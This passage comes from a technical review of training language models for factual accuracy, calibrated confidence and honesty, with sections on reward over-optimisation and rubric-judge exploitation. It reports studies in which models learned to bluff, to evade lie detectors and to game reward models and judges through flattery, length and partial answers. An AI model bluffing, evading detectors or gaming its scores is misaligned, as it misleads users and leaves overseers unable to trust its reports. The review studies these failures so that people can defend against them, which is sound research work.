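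This test is weak evidence against the online method at full scale. Amatya and colleagues ran about 11% of the published training steps, updated only a small set of added parameters and trained each method once. Before the evaluation, they predicted that the gain would be far smaller than the published one. The test is better evidence that a short, low-compute version of the training isn't enough. The test did not include Tian and colleagues' method.

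They also tested VeriScore itself, with two of them labelling 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Training on it will therefore seldom reward a false claim but will often fail to reward a true one, which may discourage obscure facts in particular. Results also depend on the choice of evidence. Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results lowered precision by about 20 points, far more than the difference between most training methods.

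### Which scores the target needed

DPO worked for factual accuracy without modification. The results depended on how developers scored answers and which answers they scored. The clearest success, confirmed by human checkers, came from checking individual claims against Wikipedia. The answers contained facts the model could plausibly know, and the tasks were narrow ones where nearly every true claim was also relevant. Where no reference text existed, developers could use the model's own confidence instead, but this gave smaller gains and usually left answers with fewer true facts.

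For general requests, a developer needs to measure whether the answer addresses the question and covers what the reader needs, as well as the share of its claims that are true. F-DPO, which corrects human preference labels that favour false answers, is another way to account for both accuracy and usefulness. Even with these additions, the evidence for broad gains in modern assistants is much weaker than the evidence for better biographies from 7-billion-parameter models in 2023. The largest reported broad gain, Chen and colleagues' 23 points, has not yet been checked by humans or replicated at full scale.

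## Can it train calibrated confidence and honesty?

Even after training for factual accuracy, a model makes some false claims, so readers need it to indicate which claims are doubtful. If a model is *calibrated*, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. To calculate the usual measure, expected calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

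A low calibration error doesn't make the stated confidence useful. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 30% of the time on the other half. If its stated confidence is always 60%, its calibration error is zero, but the reader can't tell which answers to trust.

### Why a reward for correctness teaches guessing

RLVR usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model has probability $p$ of being right, a guess scores $p$ on average and an abstention scores 0, so guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has no information about a person but names a random date as their birthday, which will be right about once in 365 attempts. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three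 times, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. They argue that such guesses persist partly because most benchmarks use the same scoring, so developers who optimise for benchmarks also reward guessing.

In a GRPO update, when one response in a group of eight is correct, an abstention has the same advantage as a wrong answer, −0.38. Training therefore makes abstention less likely whenever a guess in the same group happens to be correct.

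One remedy is to subtract a penalty $c$ for each wrong answer. Answering then earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the confidence threshold in their instructions, so that a model can adjust to it.

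A harsh penalty can also teach a model to abstain from questions it could have answered. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for errors. Before training, 70% of the model's answers were right. If it couldn't tell easy problems from hard ones, answering and abstaining would earn the same average reward at a penalty of $0.70/0.30$, or about 2.3. In both runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up answering almost nothing. In the one run with a penalty of about 3, it kept answering even though this exceeded 2.3, probably because its accuracy rose during training.

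### Rewarding an honest probability

Instead of abstaining, the model can always answer and state a confidence $q$. The reader then decides how much confidence is enough, and the developer doesn't have to fix a threshold during training. This needs a *proper scoring rule*, which is a way of scoring probabilities that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome $a$, where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected Brier score is

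$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-a)^2\big] = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$, so the expected score is lowest when $q = p$. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.21 for a confidence of 0.7, 0.22 for 0.6 and 0.25 for 0.9.

Training on the Brier score alone has an obvious flaw. A model can give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a confidence of zero and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) fix this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (a different paper from the one on forgetting whose title starts with the same words) by adding the reward for correctness:

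$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

When the model states its true probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the best policy gives the answer most likely to be right and accurately estimates the probability that it is right.

The logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule, lacks this property because it penalises a confident error without limit. The table shows the expected reward for an honest forecast when each score is added to the reward for correctness.

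| Chance that the answer is right | With the Brier score | With the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a higher reward than an honest attempt whose chance of success is below about 65%. Giving correctness more weight lowers this threshold, but never to zero. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward works for any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties if correctness has enough weight.

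The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from the text supplied with each question, so the evidence was often incomplete. They tested the model on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
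|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training for correctness only, the model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty about every answer. Adding the Brier score to the training objective almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. This also worked better than training a second large model to predict whether the first one was right.

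The trained model writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the reward improved calibration more than the analysis did. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had a calibration error of only 0.09 even without the analysis.

Calibration carried over only partly to other tasks, where an error of 0.21 means that stated confidence was still about 21 percentage points off on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers. Similarly, training on mathematics reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics, but the error remained at 0.25 on other tasks. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence the model expresses about its reasoning.

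### Comparing scores rewards exaggeration

If a developer turns Brier scores into comparison pairs, the scoring rule can stop being proper. For example, a model might be right 70% of the time on a set of questions it can't tell apart. Each pair contains the same answer with two different confidences, and the developer labels the one with the lower Brier score as preferred.

| Outcome | Frequency | Score for 60% confidence | Score for 90% confidence | Chosen |
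|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 70% | 0.16 | 0.01 | 90% |
| Answer is wrong | 30% | 0.36 | 0.81 | 60% |
| Average | | 0.22 | 0.25 | 90% in seven pairs out of ten |

The 60% forecast has the better average score, but the 90% forecast wins most comparisons. It wins by 0.15 when the answer is right and loses by 0.45 when the answer is wrong, and the labels don't record those amounts. With $\beta$ at 0.1, minimising the DPO loss multiplies the odds of saying 90% rather than 60% by about 4,800. Even the true value of 70% loses to 100% in seven pairs out of ten. Comparisons therefore favour 100% confidence whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong, and 0% whenever it is more likely wrong.

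Forecasting competitions have the same problem when only the best score wins a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes one forecaster who thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen. By reporting 95% instead, the first would expect to have an 80% chance of winning. The winner of a 2017 competition to predict basketball results said he had modelled his rivals' likely entries and chosen the submission most likely to win a prize.

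Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule for picking a winner makes honesty strictly the best policy unless it involves chance. They propose a lottery in which a forecaster's probability of winning depends on the difference in scores. For two forecasts with Brier scores $B_1$ and $B_2$, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{B_2 - B_1}{2}$$

A developer can use the same formula to draw labels for pairs at random. The 90% forecast then wins with probability 0.575 if the answer is right and 0.275 if it is wrong. This averages to 0.485, so the 60% forecast wins more often, as it should. Using these probabilities as graded labels has the same effect without the random draw.

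Graded labels from the Bradley-Terry formula are less reliable here, because the formula flattens large differences. With the original scores, the average label for the 90% forecast is 0.493, which keeps the right order. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the average to 0.576, which reverses the order.

Another solution is to average before comparing. The developer estimates how often the model is right on a set of similar questions and labels the confidence level closest to that rate as "chosen". Repeating a single question isn't enough if the model always gives the same answer, since its success rate is then either 0 or 1. A developer can also skip labels and fit the score differences directly, as REBEL does. In the example, the 60% forecast scores 0.03 better on average, so the regression learns the right order.

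Reinforcement learning on the Brier score avoids comparisons, but standard GRPO can bring the distortion back when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. Suppose all eight responses in a group give the same answer, four with 60% confidence and four with 90%. The 90% responses get an advantage of +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, however large the difference in reward. If such answers are right 70% of the time, the 90% responses have an average advantage of +0.4. Without the division, it is −0.015, which correctly favours the 60% responses. The effect is weaker in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, because differences in correctness then account for most of the standard deviation.

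### Confidence in long answers

A single confidence score isn't much help for a biography that mixes true and false sentences. In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence as they wrote. They compared GRPO with DPO on the same two starting models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It. The training mainly teaches the model to give false sentences low scores, rather than to write fewer of them.

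For the DPO pairs, GPT-4o checked each sentence of an answer against retrieved evidence and rated its accuracy from 0 to 10. The chosen version used those ratings as confidence scores, and the rejected version had the same text with different, random scores. The two versions differ only in their confidence scores, so DPO can't learn to prefer a length or writing style. This design also avoids comparing two forecasts on one outcome, but it still depends on graded ratings. If GPT-4o returned only 0 or 10, a score of 7 would never appear in a chosen answer, even for the kind of sentence that is true 70% of the time.

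For GRPO, the reward was a logarithmic score for confidence plus a small bonus for accuracy. The table shows Llama's calibration error, in percentage points. The models either wrote and scored their own answers or scored text the original model had written. The "imitation" column is for a model trained only to reproduce the chosen versions.

| Task and test set | Imitation | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
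| Own text, WildHallucinations (topics from users' chats) | 15.1 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| Own text, biographies | 26.1 | 11.1 | 6.1 |
| Own text, PopQA (people, places and other subjects) | 27.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Fixed text, WildHallucinations | 15.2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Fixed text, biographies | 25.8 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| Fixed text, PopQA | 25.9 | 6.2 | 1.7 |

Both methods did much better than imitation, and neither was consistently better than the other. The trained models' confidence scores also tracked the accuracy of individual sentences. Before training, Llama's calibration error on fixed WildHallucinations text was only 6.0, but the correlation between its scores and the sentences' accuracy was 0.09. GRPO raised the correlation to 0.57, and DPO raised it to 0.60.

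Different models supplied the labels for DPO and GRPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. GPT-4o labelled the DPO data, but a frozen copy of the model being trained checked facts for GRPO, because calling GPT-4o during training would have been too expensive. When a copy of Llama labelled the DPO data instead, DPO did slightly worse but still outperformed the strongest earlier method, which generates many answers and measures how far they agree.

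The logarithmic reward also creates the incentive that Damani and colleagues warn about, because a false sentence marked as false can earn more than an uncertain one. Under the published formula, a completely false sentence with a confidence score of 0 earns about 31.6, while a sentence with a score of 5 and an even chance of being completely true or false earns 27.7. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy after one pass through the data, but longer training might lead the policy to exploit this difference.

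### When training produces bluffing

Honesty requires both calibration and answers that reflect the information the model has. A reward can work against honesty when a program can check one answer but must accept another without checking it.

Bottman and Oblomkov use code review as an example. A model looks at a Python function and can answer "buggy", with an input on which the function fails, or "correct". A program can test the failing input, but passing tests can't prove that a function is correct. Suppose "correct" always earns $b$, and "buggy" earns $r$ if the failing input works and nothing otherwise. When the function has a bug, calling it correct is a bluff with a guaranteed reward of $b$. If the model finds a working input with probability $p$, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average, so honesty pays when

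$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

If $p$ is 0.7 and $r$ is 1, honesty has the higher expected reward when $b$ is 0.5 but not when it is 0.8. The penalty for wrong answers follows the same rule. Adding $c$ to every reward gives 0 for a wrong answer, $c$ for abstaining and $1+c$ for a correct answer, so answering has the higher expected reward when $p > c/(1+c)$. Here the guaranteed reward is for saying "I don't know", and a model that says this too often is falsely claiming ignorance.

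The researchers measured $p$ before training and tested the prediction in seven conditions, using logic puzzles, two code models and the school mathematics experiment. The model ended up almost always taking the guaranteed reward in many of the runs that started with a ratio below 1, but in none that started above 1.

Some runs slightly below 1 recovered because the model got better at finding valid evidence. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with probability equal to the model's original success rate. The two rewards had the same expected value at the start, but only the checker's rose as the attempts improved. In nine matched pairs of runs that started below 1, five models trained with the checker stayed mostly honest and two gave intermediate results, while all nine trained with the lottery ended up bluffing. The researchers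 call this a race because the success rate has to rise before honest attempts become too rare to learn from.

Functions that really are correct complicate the prediction. Training rewards "correct" on those functions, and this also makes the model more likely to say it about buggy ones. Let $\kappa$ stand for the strength of that influence relative to training on buggy functions. An update makes the model more honest only if

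$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

where $\tilde p$ is the success rate on the functions for which the model still gives both verdicts. The influence fades once the model reliably recognises correct functions. Runs slightly above a ratio of 1 can therefore move towards bluffing at first and recover later. For the two code models, honesty rose from the start only above a ratio of about 2.1.

Setting the reward for finding bugs too high causes the opposite error, where the models call correct code buggy. At a ratio of 2, the code models still recognised 79% and 78% of correct functions after 100 steps, close to their original 80% and 74%. At a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%. A developer who measured only how often the models found bugs would have missed this drop.

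Starting with a generous reward and then reducing it worked better than using the lower reward throughout. On the harder logic puzzles, models whose reward was reduced to a ratio of 0.92 ended 78% to 82% honest in three runs, compared with 20% to 47% for models trained at that ratio from the start.

The bluffing models could still tell the cases apart. On one set of logic puzzles, a simple classifier fitted before training to the model's internal activations could still separate the two kinds of puzzle in all ten models that ended up bluffing. This supports calling the behaviour bluffing, although the classifier shows only that the information was present, not how the model used it.

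The experiments used models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and at most 200 training steps, and every code result comes from a single run. The tests on code show only that the threshold is between 0.95 and 2. The researchers used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and they calculate that dividing by it would move the threshold.

### Lie detectors in preference labelling

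When no program can check an answer, a developer may use a classifier to help labellers notice lies. But the policy may then learn to avoid detection instead of becoming honest. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), a study from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tests whether this happens.

They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. An answer counted as deceptive if it contradicted the background information. For instance, if the background mentioned a fault in an app, the deceptive answer might deny it. They trained a lie detector on a Llama model's internal activations for 5% of the examples.

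Cundy and Gleave then labelled the remaining pairs with a formula instead of using human labellers. They assigned a reward of 1 to a truthful answer, −1 to a detected lie and 2 to an undetected lie, then sampled labels from the Bradley-Terry model. Under this model, an undetected lie is preferred to the truth 73% of the time. This represents a hurried reviewer who likes the false answer unless the detector flags it. They trained policies on these labels with DPO, or with GRPO and a learned reward model.

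In the main experiments, policies became mostly honest under three conditions:

- **An accurate detector.** With GRPO and a detector that caught 95% of lies, 8% of the policy's answers were deceptive. With detectors that caught less than about 70%, the figure was usually above 85%.
- **A strong KL penalty.** With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, GRPO's deception rate fell towards zero as the penalty increased. The starting model had been trained to imitate the preferred answers and was itself fairly honest.
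- **Limited exploration.** DPO kept deception below 25% across realistic levels of detector accuracy. Because it trains on fixed answers, it has less opportunity to discover which lies earn a high reward.

None of these conditions removes the incentive to lie, because the labels still favour a lie that the detector misses. DPO's better result came from optimising those labels less effectively. That did no harm in this dataset because the answers differed mainly in truthfulness. In a real assistant, the labels would also show which honest answers are more useful, and a method that optimises less effectively might learn less about that.

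The simulated labeller also followed one fixed rule, whereas people vary in what they notice and prefer. The training and test examples came from the same dataset, and a detector may be less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of deception. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size, and had already received some training in honesty. Cundy and Gleave expect detectors to become more accurate on larger models, but larger reward models to learn from fewer missed lies. They recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the policy has adapted to the detector. The strong KL penalty that kept policies honest in this experiment may be impractical for reasoning models, whose developers often weaken or drop it.

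## How does a model exploit an imperfect score?

The policies that learned to tell lies a detector missed raised their reward without becoming more honest. The same can happen with any score that differs from its target, whether the score comes from a learned reward model, a judge or a rubric.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a gap between an answer's true value and its score. Reward hacking occurs when training makes answers with high scores but lower true value more likely. The paper cites a strict definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which optimising the score must lower the expected true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *over-optimisation* similarly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a looser test, under which the policy earns a high reward from the judge used in training but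 a much lower one from a stronger judge.

### How optimisation finds the errors

A score can be accurate on almost every answer and still be dangerous to optimise. Suppose that every answer from the reference policy deserves a score of 0, and that 999 of every 1,000 get 0 but the other one gets 5. The score looks nearly perfect on a random sample, but the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$. The overrated answers therefore make up 13% of its output when $\beta$ is 1, and 96% when $\beta$ is 0.5.

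Ordinary noise does less harm. Suppose the score is $V + X$, where $V$ is the target and $X$ is an error unrelated to it, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that answers with a score of $s$ then have an average true value of

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)}$$

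If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the score is a gain in the target. The noise wastes some of the training effort, but the target still rises whenever the score does. The target usually falls only if the errors follow a pattern that training can exaggerate. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, a reward model may learn to favour length and then give high rewards to answers that are far too long.

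Wrong labels and over-optimisation therefore need different remedies. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) handles wrong labels by adding an adjustable noise term to the reward gap of each pair, with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of noise. This limits each pair's weight in the update to $\lambda$, for example 0.2, whereas in ordinary DPO the weight of a mislabelled pair can approach 1.

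That limit doesn't address overrated answers outside the data, so an added term lowers the estimated reward of answers that a baseline policy rarely gives. In the DPO version, this amounts to training the policy to imitate the baseline's answers. In their analysis of chi-squared regularisation, Huang and colleagues found that imitating the reference policy can fail, so the choice of baseline matters.

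### A true reward that rises and then falls

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true reward at many points during training, and human labels are too expensive for this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard, in place of people, and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. These smaller models represented the imperfect scores that developers learn from people's choices.

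In the main experiments, they used PPO, without a KL penalty, to optimise a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small reward model. The small model's reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, this formula fitted the gold reward well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data, and the starting policy's reward is zero. The gold reward peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. For example, if $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.2, the peak is 1.48, at a divergence of about 55. The reward falls back to zero at a divergence of about 403, and any further training leaves the policy worse than when it started.

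They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The gold reward then followed $d(a - bd)$, with different constants. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed its prediction for up to 60,000. Best-of-$n$ reached a given gold reward at a much smaller divergence than reinforcement learning did, so divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods have optimised a score.

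Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. Noise lowers $a$, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the score. Failures on unfamiliar answers mostly account for $b$, which makes the curve turn down. In the reinforcement learning runs, larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and almost the same $a$.

More comparisons also helped, but only once there were more than about 2,000. Quadrupling the number of comparisons gave a substantial gain, but using the same comparisons four times gave none. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller policy, although its gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence.

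If the curve turns down because the policy has moved beyond the reward model's training data, one remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current answers and fit a new reward model. Suppose a developer divides training into $k$ equal rounds and refreshes the reward model before each one. Gao and colleagues calculate that this raises the final gold reward by

$$b\,d\log k$$

In the example, four rounds would raise the gold reward at $d = 7.4$ from 1.48 to 3.53. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up across rounds. It can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, and they did not test it. Refreshing the reward model leaves the loss from noise unchanged.

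An ensemble of reward models addresses the same failure without new labels. If the developer uses the lowest of the models' scores, much as Barla and colleagues do with probabilities in PEPO, an answer can't get a high reward because of one model's mistake alone.

The protection an ensemble gives depends on its models making different mistakes. If they all learned from data in which longer answers usually won, they may all overrate long answers. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of their study that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking" (cited in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024).

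The experiment with a gold model also leaves out one source of error, the gap between the labels and what people want. It measures only how far a learned score departs from its labels, so real over-optimisation can be worse than these curves suggest.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that it over-optimises in much the same way. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ and three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). SLiC stops pushing two answers apart once the gap between them reaches a fixed size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

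The win rate rose and then fell as the divergence from the reference policy increased. The formula from the gold-model experiment also fitted these results, with about half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

With a weak KL constraint, most runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model peaked after only a quarter of the data and got worse before the first pass was complete. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than the other two methods and showed little or no over-optimisation on the largest model, which fits the fact that it is designed to target a finite gap.

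Rafailov and colleagues think the cause is the problem described earlier, that a loss on pairs does not determine the probability of any other answer. They tested this by training a small network on one comparison, with only a few possible sequences to choose from. Under all three losses, the network moved substantial probability to sequences outside that comparison.

These results suggest stopping early, but the training figures don't show when. In the Reddit experiments, models of the same size that had a lower loss or ranked more pairs correctly did not reliably write better summaries. Barla and colleagues warn against relying on the loss on held-out pairs, because it is only loosely related to the quality of the model's answers. To decide when to stop, a developer has to sample answers during training and judge them by some measure other than the loss.

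Penalising length did not stop the models from over-optimising either. It changed the balance between win rate and divergence, but at small divergences the penalised model did worse than the ordinary one. Length also explained more of the variation in implicit rewards for smaller models than for larger ones.

### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, and a very small move can do only limited damage if the target is bounded. When every answer's true value lies between 0 and 1, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that the average can't fall by more than

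$$\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$$

The fall is at most 0.1 at a divergence of 0.02, but at a divergence of 2 the limit rises to 1 and guarantees nothing. Useful training often needs a much larger divergence, and safety then depends on how accurate the score is.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked only as early stopping. At a given divergence, policies had the same gold reward with or without the penalty, but the penalty raised the small reward model's score, which widened the gap between that score and the gold reward. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

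Even a tiny divergence may offer no protection if the score can be enormously wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies *heavy-tailed* scores, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. They prove that for any target average score and any divergence limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

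The policy exploits an imperfect score by giving slightly more probability to a few answers with huge scoring errors. For example, suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$ under the reference policy. The new policy raises that chance to $10/t$ but keeps the relative probabilities the same among answers with errors above $t$, and among the rest.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of answers above it, reference policy | Share above it, new policy | KL divergence | Gain in average score | Largest gain at this divergence with normal errors |
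|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 15 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 1 in $10^{15}$ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 15 | 0.07 |
| 10 million | 1 in $10^{21}$ | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 15 | 0.008 |

The last column assumes a standard deviation of 1. As $t$ grows, the score gain stays at 15 while the divergence shrinks towards zero. The target hardly changes because almost all the answers stay the same. The objective also has no maximum for any $\beta$, since a developer could replace the 10 with any larger number.

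This result depends on the errors being heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the target, and the target has no upper limit, lowering $\beta$ raises the target without limit. Light tails alone don't guarantee this. In one of their examples, quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for very good and very bad answers, but its error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with a quality between −1 and 1.

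The errors in this example are zero on average at every level of quality. But a mediocre answer gets a score above 5 more than 10,000 times as often as an excellent one does, so selecting for very high scores selects mediocre answers. (Kwa and colleagues give their average quality as 0 in the limit. It should be 1, because high scores still favour the best of the mediocre answers, but the conclusion is the same.)

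Real reward models mostly seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were roughly normally distributed, but those for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with extreme rewards. If a model output the highest-reward string they found 1% of the time, this would produce a divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A more powerful search might find worse cases.

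If light tails are typical, the falling gold reward needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think errors are related to quality, so the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. But they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the two they tested.

A developer can remove the risk from heavy tails by capping the score, but this is unsuitable if extreme values of the target matter. A trading system with clipped rewards, for example, would be penalised no more for a huge loss than for a large one. A bounded score can still be wrong, and policies exploit rubric rewards even though these usually lie between 0 and 1.

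### A judge's mistakes and a rubric's gaps

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study listed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes two ways a model can exploit an imperfect score. In a *verifier failure*, the judge marks a criterion as met when the answer doesn't meet it. In a *rubric-design failure*, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric omits something important.

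The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. They trained it twice in each field, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three models from other developers or newer generations (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the results but took no part in training.

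Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. Separately, judges without the rubric compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Medical, weak judge | Medical, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
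| Agreement with panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly accepted before training | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no trend | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no trend |
| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

With the weak judge, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's reward levelled off. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on medical prompts. Part of the rise in rejected credits may reflect slower progress rather than more exploitation, since ordinary judging errors make up a larger share of new credits when there are fewer real improvements. But the model trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, an outside test with rubrics written by physicians.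 Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, then grouped the explanations. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug but not the required dose. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29%, it accepted a related but different claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

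A stronger judge reduces verifier failure, but the rubric can still reward the wrong thing. After medical training with the strong judge, the models on the judging panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers scored 1.07 points out of 7 higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

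The rubrics' weights may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to meeting 42.5%, but from 51.6% to 49.6% of the second kind. Answers also became longer and contained more false claims.

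This evidence is correlational, and no one has yet done the obvious experiment of retraining with more weight on errors and irrelevance. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, and the judges that preferred the original model were other models rather than people. Still, all three judges agreed on the direction of the changes, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to be the cause.

Early stopping can help with verifier failure, and the study offers a way to choose when to stop without consulting the panel. The developer puts the rubric in the prompt, samples answers from the policy, and measures how much less probable the same answers are when the rubric is absent. If the difference shrinks, the policy is learning to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the weak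 judge's reward kept rising until the end or close to it. However, the measure can't reveal a badly designed rubric, because a policy may learn to follow that rubric perfectly.

### Whether a better judge is enough

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual exploits as flattery, self-praise and unnecessary length, and introduces a testbed that gives a judge a known bias. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, policies found six of eight such biases, taking between 68 and 478 training steps. Biases less related to the task took longer to find. A short trial run may therefore show no exploits only because the policy hasn't found the flaw yet.

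The same review describes an experiment comparing judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't. Policies exploited non-reasoning judges regardless of the judges' size. Policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger "gold" judge used for evaluation, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. The two judges' agreement was not evidence of quality in this experiment.

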